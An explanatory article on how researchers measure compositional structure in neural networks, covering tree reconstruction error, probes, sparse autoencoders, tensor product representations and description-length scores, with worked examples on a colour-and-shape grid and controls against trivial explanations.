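# Measuring compositional structure in neural networks and ruling out trivial explanations

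## What it means for a network to be compositional, and how the claim can be trivial

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights or parameters. Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same for every input. When the network receives an input, such as a picture, it multiplies and adds its way through a series of layers. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations, which change with the input. Researchers have two basic tools for studying what happens inside the network. A probe is a small model trained to read some property off the activations, such as whether the picture has anything blue in it. Ablation means removing a piece of the network, usually by setting some numbers to zero, and checking what the network can no longer do.

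Many tasks break into simpler ones. For example, computing (3 + 4) × 2 takes an addition and a multiplication. A task is compositional when the answers to its subtasks, plus a rule for combining them, determine the correct output. A network that gets a compositional task right may contain one component per subtask and reuse it wherever that subtask appears, or it may instead have stored a separate answer for every combination. The difference affects how the network handles combinations it wasn't trained on and whether people can understand it piece by piece. Researchers have built several methods to measure compositional structure, but without the right control, most of them can give a good score to a network that has no reusable parts.

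### Two codes for one task

The smallest useful example has four pictures: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The network must name the colour and the shape. The subtasks are "which colour?" and "which shape?", and the combining rule just puts the two words side by side. Suppose the network has a middle layer of four units, each of which is on (1) or off (0). It could use them in either of these ways:

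| Picture | Shared-part code (red, blue, circle, square) | Lookup code (one unit per combination) |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| red square | 1 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| blue circle | 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| blue square | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 |

In the shared-part code, one pair of units represents colour and another pair represents shape, so the blue unit is active for both blue circles and blue squares. In the lookup code, each unit responds to a single combination, so the blue circle and the blue square share no active units. An output layer can produce the right two words for all four pictures from either code, so you can't tell from those answers which code the network uses. Both codes use four units here, so size doesn't distinguish them either, but it would on a larger grid. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, the shared-part code needs 50 units and the lookup code needs 625.

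Ablation does distinguish the two codes. Zeroing the colour pair in the shared-part code makes the network lose colour for every picture, but it can still tell circles from squares. Zeroing units in the lookup code can't do this, because it always removes colour and shape together.

Researchers can also distinguish the two codes with a held-out combination, which is a combination of familiar parts that they exclude from training, such as a blue circle. A network with the shared-part code can learn its blue unit from blue squares and its circle unit from red circles, so the first blue circle it receives activates both units. In the lookup code, the blue-circle unit has had no training.

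### The definition from Montague

Philosophers of language worked on this long before there were networks to ask about. Their principle of compositionality, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents it, makes the meaning of a complex phrase a function of the meanings of its parts and of how they combine. In 1970 the logician Richard Montague turned the principle into algebra, and Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, applied the algebra to learned representations. Write f(x) for the activations that go with x. The representation is compositional if there is an operation \* on activation vectors, the composition function, such that

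f(whole) = f(part a) \* f(part b)

for every whole and its parts. Mathematicians call such an f a homomorphism: putting the parts together and then applying f gives the same result as applying f to each part and then putting the results together. The demand has some bite because a part has one vector, which must serve everywhere. Whatever f(blue) is, it has to work in the blue square as well as in the blue circle.

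If \* is ordinary vector addition, the shared-part code passes. Blue is 0100 and circle is 0010, so their sum is 0110, the code for the blue circle, and the other three pictures work the same way. No choice of part vectors works for the lookup code. If addition worked, f(blue circle) + f(red square) would equal f(blue square) + f(red circle), because each side contains red, blue, circle and square once. Both sums are 1111 in the shared-part code, but in the lookup code one is 0110 and the other is 1001.

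That verdict depends on having settled on addition beforehand, which turns out to matter a great deal.

### Behaviour, activations and weights

Calling a network compositional can be a claim about its behaviour, its activations or its weights. The claim about behaviour is that the network answers correctly on new combinations of familiar parts. The claim about activations is that the vectors inside the network are built from reusable part vectors, as in Montague's equation. The claim about weights is that the network has separate machinery for each subtask and combines the results. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, call this last property structural compositionality. On their definition, each subtask has its own subnetwork (a subset of the weights) that performs it and not the other subtask, and removing that subnetwork leaves performance on the other subtask largely intact.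 A network that doesn't meet this definition has learned only what they call the conjunction of the subtasks.

People often confuse these claims. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, trace much of the confusion to a 1988 argument by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and Fodor and Pylyshyn took this as evidence that human mental representations have structure. Most of the benchmarks that cite their argument check outputs rather than representations.

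Good performance on a test is weak evidence that a network has compositional structure unless the test requires that structure. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal psychology, in which researchers used a matching task to test whether animals grasp "same" and "different". Some animals solved it by responding to how varied the displayed items were, without reasoning about relations. Critics raised a similar problem with SCAN, a 2018 benchmark of made-up commands such as "jump twice", arguing within the year that simple modelling tricks were enough for a good score without structured representations.

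The clearest demonstration that networks can behave identically but differ internally comes from very small networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw one image by taking in a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images together. The others learned to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the usual training method. The picture's coordinates are the only possible inputs, so the networks produce the same output on every input. The Picbreeder network is orderly inside, with single weights that change one meaningful thing, such as how far the mouth opens, while the trained networks are a patchwork. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models resemble the patchwork too, but this remains a hypothesis.

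Two networks that give the same output for every input can still behave differently when training continues, because they compute that output differently. For example, one network can compute y = |x| as k·(r(x) + r(−x)), where r sets negative numbers to zero and k = 1. Another can compute it as k₁·r(x) + k₂·r(−x), with both constants at 1. If each is then trained only on positive x, towards a slightly steeper slope, the first network steepens both halves together because they share k, while the second changes only k₁ and loses the symmetry. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran similar experiments, repeatedly training networks to a new slope and back on half the inputs, then checking the other half. When the new slope was close to the old one, hand-built networks that encoded the symmetry once forgot much less than networks trained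 from scratch, but a large change in slope could break the hand-built representation too.

Activations can also contain structure that the weights don't use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a model whose inputs x and y happen to lie on a complicated curve throughout the data. The model treats x and y as unrelated, but its activations still trace out the curve because they are transformed inputs. A researcher who studies only the activations may therefore think the model uses the curve. The post argues that such methods risk finding features of the activations while missing features of the model. Similarly, a layer may hold a perfect shared-part code for the colour-and-shape grid while the weights after it build one detector per combination and look the answer up.

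### Failing on new combinations

A network can fail on held-out combinations and still have compositional structure. Lepori and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian classifier that is fully compositional because it represents colour and shape as two explicit, separate variables. Suppose a picture of a blue circle favours blue over red by four to one, but the classifier's prior expectation is that nineteen objects in twenty are red. The prior outweighs the evidence, giving odds of 19 to 4 for red, so the classifier reports a red circle despite its compositional structure.

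Vegner and colleagues add a more mundane possibility, which becomes more likely as systems grow. An early module may have well-structured representations, but a later module may not use that structure. In the grid, an output layer that never produced the words "blue circle" in training may have learned to suppress that pair, whatever the colour and shape units do. They compare this to a child who has a concept but doesn't show it in an experiment because they are distracted or uninterested. A failed generalisation test therefore can't show whether the structure is missing or is present but unused. Telling these apart requires examining the network's internals.

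### Four trivial explanations

Inspecting a network's internals can also mislead. For measurement purposes, a claim of compositionality is trivial when the apparent structure does not show that the network has reusable parts.

The easiest mistake is to leave the composition function unrestricted. For the lookup code, we can define blue \* circle as 0010, blue \* square as 0001, and so on through the grid. Montague's equation then holds exactly, and Andreas proved that some such \* exists whenever every input has its own breakdown into parts. The perfect fit is vacuous because we could get one for any code.

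Philosophers of language had already argued about this. In 1994 Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that any assignment of meanings can be re-encoded as a compositional one from which the original meanings can still be recovered. The re-encoding replaces a word's meaning with a table of cases. "High" gets one entry for combining with "wall" and another for combining with "seas", so even the idiom "high seas" counts as compositional. Zadrozny concluded that the definition of compositionality must restrict which functions can combine meanings, and illustrated this with numerals. If 473 is read as 47 followed by 3, its value is 10 × 47 + 3, and the same formula works for every numeral. If it is read as 4 followed by 73, no polynomial in the two values works in general, because what the 4 contributes depends on how many digits come after it. So when only polynomials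 are allowed, the grammar that splits off the last digit has a compositional semantics, and the grammar that splits off the first digit doesn't.

Two replies appeared in 1998. Westerståhl, in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, pointed out that compositionality really fails when two expressions have the same meaning but swapping one for the other changes the meaning of the whole. Zadrozny's tables remove every such failure by giving the two expressions different meanings, for no independent reason. Westerståhl added that if this is allowed, there is a simpler method, since any one-to-one assignment of meanings is automatically compositional. Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier objected that the tables were not the meanings Zadrozny had started from, and that mapping each expression to itself would work equally well. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy,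 and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answered that the tables, unlike expressions mapped to themselves, carry meaning, and that the critics had tacitly added a condition about synonyms that is not in the standard definition.

Westerståhl's remark about one-to-one assignments is especially relevant to networks. Activations are long lists of real numbers, and two different inputs seldom produce exactly the same list. The map from inputs to activations is therefore usually one-to-one, and an unrestricted \* can then fit it perfectly, whatever the network's structure. Researchers can guard against this by choosing a narrow class of composition functions before looking at the activations, then testing the fit on combinations that weren't used to obtain it, which a lookup table of known cases would not cover.

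A lookup solution can also appear to have shared parts when tested with a probe. A linear probe trained to detect blue in the lookup code learns to add the third and fourth units, and it is right every time even though the network has no blue unit. But if the probe's training data contains no blue circles, the probe doesn't learn to put weight on the third unit, so it fails to detect blue in blue circles. A probe trained on the same examples in the shared-part code would detect it.

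Compositional structure can also come from the input rather than from training. Suppose colour and shape reach the network as separate blocks of numbers, c and s, as they would if the input were the two words "blue circle". The first layer first computes W₁c + W₂s, which is a colour vector plus a shape vector whatever the weights are. Even in an untrained network with random weights, this sum will therefore get a perfect score on a test for additive parts.

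This concern also arises for large language models, where a popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with up to about seven billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as those from the trained models. One of the paper's two explanations is that text already has sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. The obvious control, which the paper used, is to run the whole measurement on a null model, a network that cannot have learned the structure in question.

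Finally, the search may create the part it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting settings. In one case, with about 131,000 features on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The other 70% could still be real, since each run could find a different portion of a larger set, but a single run's list depends partly on its starting settings. Searches for subnetworks carry a similar risk, and some of the patterns Lepori and colleagues found did not differ significantly from what the same search found in random networks.

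A search can also make the opposite error and find a lookup code where the network uses a shared-part code. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives an example with the same grid. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately, so the shared-part code is the true description. A sparse autoencoder with four features will still learn "blue circle", "blue square" and the rest, because its sparsity penalty favours one active feature per picture over two.

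### The intersective sense of "trivial"

In research on emergent communication, where artificial agents invent signals to solve a shared problem, "trivially compositional" means something else. Steinert-Threlkeld (2020), in *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality*, uses it for systems in which the meaning of a complex signal is always the overlap of the meanings of its parts. "Blue circle" works like that, because it picks out the things that are both blue and circles. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, contrast this with "good cook", which does not pick out the cooks who are also good people. Steinert-Threlkeld's example is a skilful rock climber who is also a cook. He isn't necessarily a skilful cook, so the meaning of "skilful cook" can't be just the overlap of "skilful" and "cook".

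A clearer name for this is intersective composition. Steinert-Threlkeld proved that a common experimental set-up guarantees it. In this set-up, agents talk about a fixed set of situations in messages of fixed length, and succeed only if the listener identifies the exact situation. The meaning of a signal in a given position is defined as the set of situations in which the speaker uses it there. Intersecting these sets over a whole message leaves every situation that produces that message. If communication is perfect, there is exactly one. The proof uses nothing about colours or shapes, so it also covers a code that assigns messages to situations at random, as long as no two situations share a message.

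Korbak and colleagues tested whether existing measures could detect richer forms of compositionality. They wrote nine artificial codes for 25 colours and 25 shapes, some with negation, word order or dependence on context, and scored each code with seven measures. Most measures gave the richer codes low scores, as if they had no compositional structure. The exception was tree reconstruction error, which Andreas based on Montague's equation.

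The two senses of "trivial" conflict on the grid. The shared-part code is fully intersective, so it is trivially compositional in Steinert-Threlkeld's sense, yet it is the one with parts the network can reuse.

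## Rebuilding activations from parts

Tree reconstruction error (TRE) measures how far a network's activations are from satisfying Montague's equation. Trained networks almost never satisfy it exactly, so Andreas proposed searching for the part vectors that come closest and measuring the error that remains. The method needs a set of inputs, the network's activations for each one, and the correct breakdown of each input into parts. Because researchers must supply this breakdown, they can use TRE to test a structure they already have in mind but not to discover one.

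### The algorithm

1. Write a derivation for each input, which is a tree showing how its parts combine. For a blue circle this is just ⟨blue, circle⟩. A pair of objects needs a deeper tree, such as ⟨⟨green, square⟩, ⟨blue, triangle⟩⟩.
2. Choose a distance between activation vectors.
3. Choose a composition function \*.
4. Give each part a vector of adjustable numbers and combine these vectors up each tree. The prediction for a blue circle is v(blue) \* v(circle).
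5. Adjust the part vectors, usually by gradient descent, until the total distance between the predictions and the real activations is as small as possible.
6. Record the distance that remains for each input and average it over all the inputs.

That average is the TRE. A low value means the activations are close to compositional, and zero means Montague's equation holds exactly. If the composition function has its own adjustable numbers, step 5 fits those too.

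Step 3 is where the score can become meaningless. As Andreas proved, an unrestricted composition function can fit perfectly, because it can be a table that lists the network's activations for each pair of parts. If every part has a different vector and no two inputs share a derivation, the table never needs two answers in one place. The TRE is then zero, even if the activations are random numbers. (In deeper trees the output of one table entry is the input to another, so the argument also needs different subtrees to have different activations. With real-valued activations they nearly always do.)

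### What a lookup code scores

If the composition function is addition and the distance is squared distance, the shared-part code has a TRE of 0 because addition fits it exactly.

The lookup code can't fit exactly, but it gets surprisingly close. The best additive prediction for a picture is the average vector for its colour, plus the average vector for its shape, minus the average over all four pictures. For the red circle this is

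(½, ½, 0, 0) + (½, 0, ½, 0) − (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) = (¾, ¼, ¼, −¼).

The real vector is (1, 0, 0, 0), so each number is off by ¼ and the squared error is 4 × 1/16 = ¼. The other three pictures have the same error. Predicting the overall average for every picture would give a squared error of ¾, so addition explains two thirds of the variance even though the code has no shared parts.

On a grid of n colours and n shapes, this share is 2/(n + 1). Each of the n² pictures has a squared error of 1 − 1/n² around the overall average, for a total of n² − 1. Beyond that average, an additive model has n − 1 independent ways to vary with colour and n − 1 with shape. In a lookup code, each of these accounts for one unit of squared error, so the model accounts for 2(n − 1) of the total, which is a share of 2/(n + 1). Independent random vectors, one per picture, give the same share on average.

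A raw score should therefore be compared with this baseline. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, the baseline is 1/13, or about 8%, so explaining 67% of the variance would be impressive. On the two-by-two grid, the same score only matches the baseline, so it is not evidence of compositional structure.

Holding out a combination separates the codes more sharply. Suppose we fit the part vectors to three pictures and then predict the blue circle. Addition forces the prediction to be

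f(red circle) + f(blue square) − f(red square).

In the shared-part code, this gives 1010 + 0101 − 1001 = 0110, which is exactly right. In the lookup code, it gives (1, −1, 0, 1), while the real vector is (0, 0, 1, 0), so the squared error is 4. Guessing the average of the other three pictures gives an error of 4/3. The additive model explained two thirds of the variance when fitted to all four pictures, but its error on the held-out picture is three times that of the guess. On larger grids, the held-out error is (n + 1)/(n − 1) times that of the guess, so addition always has a larger error on a lookup code, though only 8% larger at n = 25.

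The choice of distance also matters. The largest number in the reconstruction (¾, ¼, ¼, −¼) is in the right place, and the same is true for every picture on a grid of any size. If we compared only the most active unit, the additive fit would get a perfect score on the lookup code. It would still fail on the held-out blue circle, where the correct unit gets 0 and two wrong ones get 1.

### TRE on trained networks

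Andreas first used TRE to follow a network through training. The network received two pictures of coloured handwritten digits that shared a concept, such as "digit 8 on a black background", and classified whether a third picture fitted it. Andreas computed the TRE of the network's vector for the concept, using addition as the composition function and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors. He also estimated the mutual information between the pictures and the vector, which measures how much information the vector carries about the pictures. Both quantities rose early in training and later fell together, with a correlation of 0.70 over ten runs. This fits the hypothesis that networks develop compositional representations as they discard irrelevant information.

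TRE can also be low because the vectors vary little. A network that gave every input the same vector would have a TRE of zero, since part vectors that all point one way add up to a vector pointing that way. Andreas attributes the low values at the start of training to representations that encode little about the inputs. The later fall could also partly reflect a drop in variation. Dividing the TRE by the variation among the vectors would help to separate this effect from compositional structure.

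Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019) faced a similar problem in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning* when they compared image networks trained by different methods. Some methods produce vectors that are easy to decompose into almost any set of parts. Variational autoencoders, for example, learn to compress and rebuild images under a penalty that pushes the compressed vectors towards a bell-curve distribution. So Sylvain et al. computed the TRE once with real attributes, such as wing colour, and once with random ones, then divided the first by the second. A ratio near 1 means the real attributes fit no better than random ones.

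They compared the ratio with accuracy on classes absent from training, which the networks had to recognise from their attributes. Lower ratios went with higher accuracy, with correlations of −0.90 for a dataset of birds, −0.60 for animals and −0.30 for scenes. The scene attributes were averages over a whole class, so they often didn't match individual images.

This control depends on how the random attributes are assigned. When all the images of a bird species share the same real attributes, those attributes will fit the activations better than attributes that vary randomly from image to image, even if the network stores one unrelated vector per species. Shuffling the attributes between whole species removes that advantage.

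### Phrases in language models

Language allows a stricter test, because the parts of a phrase have their own activations. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, took 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed English text and tried to predict each phrase's vector from the vectors that the same language model produced for its two parts. The part vectors were fixed, so only the composition function could be optimised. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which are small by today's standards.

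They tried plain addition, copying one half, a weighted sum, a weighted sum plus a constant vector (an affine function), and a small neural network, and tested each on held-out phrases. The affine function did best in most cases. For BERT, it gave the left half a weight of 12 and the right half a weight of 20.

The raw similarities between predicted and real vectors were very high, but a language model's vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone, so any two of them are similar. Liu and Neubig therefore divided the predicted vector's distance to the real phrase's vector by its distance to the vector of a randomly chosen phrase. The affine function still performed best in most cases by this measure.

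This control doesn't address a problem with one of their two ways of representing a phrase, averaging the vectors of all its tokens (words or pieces of words). If a token's vector didn't depend on its neighbours, the average for a phrase would be a weighted average of the averages for its two parts, whatever the model had learned. Their other method avoids this by using the vector of a single summary token.

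Although the phrase vectors were predictable, the models' scores had little relation to human judgments of how far a phrase's meaning follows from its parts. Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases, in a set that matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. Their ratings correlated with the models' scores at 0.19 at most, and close to zero for several models. Andreas had found a somewhat stronger link for noun compounds in an older kind of word vector (a correlation of −0.34, negative because a low TRE means a good fit). The best-fitting compounds included "polo shirt" and "research project", and the worst included "nest egg" and "lip service". Liu and Neubig point out that in earlier sets of word pairs the more frequent pairs also tend to get higher human ratings, so correlations on those sets may partly reflect frequency.

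### Scores that don't rebuild anything

Researchers who study the signals that artificial agents invent have their own measures. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications in this field. Two of the field's measures need no composition function, so they seem to avoid the problem of choosing one.

Topographic similarity measures two distances for every pair of inputs. The first is the number of parts that differ between the inputs, and the second is the distance between their messages, such as the number of letters that must change. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. On the grid, with units in place of letters, the shared-part code scores 1, because pictures that differ in one part differ in two units and those that differ in both parts differ in four. In the lookup code, every pair of pictures differs in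 two units, so there is no variation to correlate and the score is undefined.

Positional disentanglement measures how far each position in a message is devoted to one attribute. A position's score is the information it shares with the attribute it shares most with, minus the information it shares with the second-highest attribute, divided by the position's entropy (how much it varies). The scores are then averaged over positions. In the shared-part code, the red unit shares one bit with colour and none with shape, and its entropy is one bit, so it scores 1. In the lookup code, each unit shares about 0.31 bits with colour and the same amount with shape, so it scores 0.

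Both measures score the grid correctly, but they assume composition takes a particular form. Suppose we number the colours and shapes and send two letters, the first standing for colour minus shape and the second for colour plus shape. A listener can recover both numbers with simple arithmetic. But each letter carries as much information about colour as about shape, so the positional disentanglement is 0, as it is for the lookup code.

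This "rotated" code is one of nine that Korbak and colleagues tested, and one of six that were compositional without being intersective. In another of the six, the same letter meant a colour in first position and a shape in second. In a third, the agents had a word for "box" but could refer to a circle only as "not box". Two further codes had no structure. One gave each combination its own random pair of letters, and the other drew every letter at random. TRE detected all six non-intersective compositional codes, while topographic similarity, positional disentanglement and three other measures detected at most the simplest of them, such as those with negation and word order.

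For this test Korbak and colleagues used the composition function Aθ + Bθ′, where A and B are matrices learned along with the part vectors. Plain addition gave similar results, which may seem odd for a code like the rotated one. The explanation is the distance they chose. Their reconstruction assigns a score to every possible letter, and the error is small when the right letter has the highest score. For the letter that stands for colour plus shape, give letter number k the score

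2k × (colour + shape) − k² = (2k × colour − k²) + (2k × shape).

The right-hand side is a colour term plus a shape term, so addition can produce it, and the score is highest when k equals colour plus shape. This leniency also means that addition would fit a pure lookup code perfectly if each combination had its own single letter, just as in the most-active-unit test on the grid. The unstructured codes in the experiment did badly because they reused a small alphabet at random.

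Korbak and colleagues also tried a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units as the composition function. It gave low errors even to the two unstructured codes, and it failed to identify one of the compositional ones. The problem Andreas proved therefore arises in practice, even with a fairly small composition function. Besides testing on held-out combinations, one could penalise a composition function for its complexity.

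### Binding parts to roles

Addition ignores order, so it gives "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" the same vector. Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, fix this by pairing each part, called a filler, with a role such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has a vector. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a table called the outer product, and the sum of these tables represents the sentence.

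As an example, let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "dogs chase cats" has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding the word vectors would have given (1, 1) both times. Multiplying this table by a role vector recovers the word in that role. With other role vectors, the multiplier may have to be a different vector, but a suitable one exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. To compare the table with a network's activations, researchers flatten it into a vector, multiply it by a learned matrix W and usually add a constant b:

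activations ≈ W(Σ fillerᵢ ⊗ roleᵢ) + b.

For any one role, this is a matrix applied to the filler's vector, so Aθ + Bθ′ is the case with two roles.

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen and colleagues fitted this formula to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. An encoder compressed a sequence of up to six digits into one vector, and a decoder produced the output from that vector. The researchers didn't know which roles a network used, so they tried six schemes. In five of them, a digit's role was its position from the left, its position from the right, both positions together, its two neighbours, or its place in a tree. The sixth, a "bag of words", gave all digits the same role and so ignored their order.

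They then ran a test that a plain reconstruction error can't provide. They removed the encoder, fed the reconstructed vector to the original decoder without further training, and counted how often the output was correct. They call this the substitution accuracy:

| Task | From left | From right | Both ends | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sequence | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
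| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The copying and reversing models have the same architecture and the same kind of input, but left-to-right roles work for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing, so the structure can't simply come from the input. Flexibility doesn't explain the results either. The neighbour scheme, which allows 121 roles, does much worse than the scheme that counts from both ends, which allows 21, on every task except sorting. Sorting doesn't depend on the order of the input, so a bag of words does nearly as well there as any other scheme.

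Substitution also ties the measurement to what the network uses, because the network's own decoder has to work from the reconstruction. But it can be too lenient, like the most-active-unit test. If a decoder's output depended only on which unit was most active, an additive reconstruction of a lookup code would pass. The test therefore still needs new combinations. In this experiment, all 50,000 sequences were different and 5,000 were reserved for testing, so the test sequences combined familiar digits and positions in new ways.

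Older sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, looked much less structured. McCoy and colleagues divided the reconstruction errors for four of them by the error from fitting random vectors. For InferSent, the result was 0.19 with a bag of words and 0.16 with the best structured scheme. Only the Stanford sentiment model showed a large difference, with 0.27 for the bag of words and 0.17 for tree roles. The researchers suspected that the encoders' training tasks didn't depend much on sentence structure.

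Hand-made role schemes fail when nobody thinks of the right one. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) studied a recurrent network that scored 98.5% on SCAN, the benchmark of made-up commands. No hand-made scheme had a substitution accuracy above 44%. The researchers trained a second network to assign the roles itself, using mixtures of up to 50 available roles, and substitution accuracy rose to 94.8%.

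Learning the role scheme could again make the fit too flexible, since the role-assigning network reads the command and could do some of the processing itself. Two checks provide evidence against this. When they allowed each word only one role and refitted the rest, accuracy was still 92.4%. They also studied the training commands and wrote explicit rules for assigning roles, which matched the network's choices on 98.7% of test commands. For instance, one role always went to the last word before "after".

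Soulos and colleagues also edited single parts of an encoding. They took the encoding of "jump opposite left", subtracted the vector for "opposite" in its role and added the vector for "around" in the same role. The decoder then produced the actions for "jump around left". Most such edits worked, even several in a row. These edits are better evidence of reusable parts than replacing the whole encoding, because one word's vector has to work inside commands it wasn't taken from.

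### Recent language models

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) introduces homomorphism error, which, like TRE, measures how far representations depart from Montague's equation. The experiments use small transformers and synthetic data, so the paper leaves open how the measure behaves in large pretrained models.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted tensor products to models' representations of sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and 5 verbs. For three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, they used the activations at the full stop, which earlier work had found to summarise the sentence. The tensor products explained over 60% of the variance for these models, and over 90% for three models designed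 to produce sentence vectors.

In the grid calculation, addition over subject, verb and object would explain only about 0.5% of the variance in a lookup code over whole sentences if the data contained all of the roughly 29,600 possible sentences. So such a code can't account for 60%. Structure inherited from the input might account for part of it, because a transformer mixes word vectors by weighted averaging even when its weights are random.

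The unexplained variance may or may not affect the model's behaviour. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences, Zhang and McCoy explained 94% of the variance, and decoders given the reconstructions still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time, so the missing 6% made almost no difference. When up to 40% of the variance in a language model is unexplained, only a test of the model's behaviour can show whether it matters.

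In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran such tests and found tensor product structure in seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They studied GPT-OSS-20B in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language. Replacing the original representations with the formula's output left behaviour largely unchanged. When they edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's, the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

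The networks could still be using a lookup table, with a separate entry for each pair of a word and a role. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, W can assign any activations to each pair. The formula would then fit even if "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" had nothing in common. In the 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues tested this by fitting the formula to sentences in which "scientist" appeared but was never the subject. The fitted formula also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, which it couldn't have done if the networks stored each pair separately.

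## Comparing description lengths

Researchers who use TRE have to restrict the composition function in advance, because an unrestricted one can fit anything. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) instead allow any composition function but penalize its length. A table with an entry for every combination is still allowed, but it takes a lot of space to write down. They call the resulting score representational compositionality, and they kept the idea in a revised version, *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (2025).

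The measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a program that prints a million random digits has to contain all of them.

### Four terms and a ratio

Let Z be the list of activation vectors that a network produces for a sample of inputs. The method assumes that the shortest program for Z writes a "sentence" for each input and then translates the sentences into vectors. These sentences aren't English. They are strings of symbols, and the right ones are whichever make the whole program shortest, so researchers don't have to supply a breakdown into parts as they do for TRE. The program's length has four terms:

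- **Language, K(p_w).** This describes how probable each sentence is, so that common sentences can have short codes.
- **Sentences, K(W|p_w).** This is the cost of writing down the sentence for every input. A sentence with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
- **Semantics, K(f).** The function f turns a sentence into a vector. It plays the role of the composition function, and its length includes any word vectors it uses.
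- **Reconstruction error, K(Z|W,f).** The function f predicts a bell curve for each number in the vector. The further the real number is from the middle of the curve, the more bits it takes to correct the prediction.

The four terms add up to K(Z). The score divides this total by the sum of the last two terms, which is written K(Z|W):

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W).

The lowest possible score is 1. A high score means the vectors take many bits to describe from scratch but few bits once the sentences are known.

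Sometimes the sentences already exist. They might be image captions, or the colour and shape labels for the pictures in the grid. If W^L stands for these external sentences, the score becomes

C^L(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W^L),

where the bottom is the length of the best semantics for those particular sentences plus the remaining error. With colour and shape labels, this version asks much the same question as TRE, but with a penalty for complicated composition functions.

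### A worked example

Suppose each sentence has three words from a vocabulary of 10, which allows 1,000 sentences. We sample 1,000 inputs. Each vector has 30 numbers stored at 8 bits each, so it takes 240 bits to store.

If the vectors have nothing in common, f must be a lookup table with 1,000 entries of 240 bits each, or 240,000 bits in total. If the network instead has a vector of 10 numbers for each word and joins three of these vectors end to end, f only needs to store 10 × 10 × 8 = 800 bits. In both cases, the sentences take about 9,970 bits, because they contain 3,000 words at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits each.

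| | Lookup table | Shared word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Language and sentences | 9,970 | 9,970 |
| Semantics | 240,000 | 800 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| C(Z) | 1.04 | 13.5 |

A fourth word would give the table ten times as many entries, but there would still be only ten word vectors.

This calculation assumes that all sentences are equally likely, that f reproduces every vector exactly, and that the 8-bit numbers can't be compressed further. It ignores the few lines of code that look up a word or join vectors. It also gives the table an entry for every possible sentence, although a random sample of 1,000 would miss about 370 of them. Leaving those out would raise the lookup score only to about 1.07. The most important assumption is that the best sentences have three words from a vocabulary of ten.

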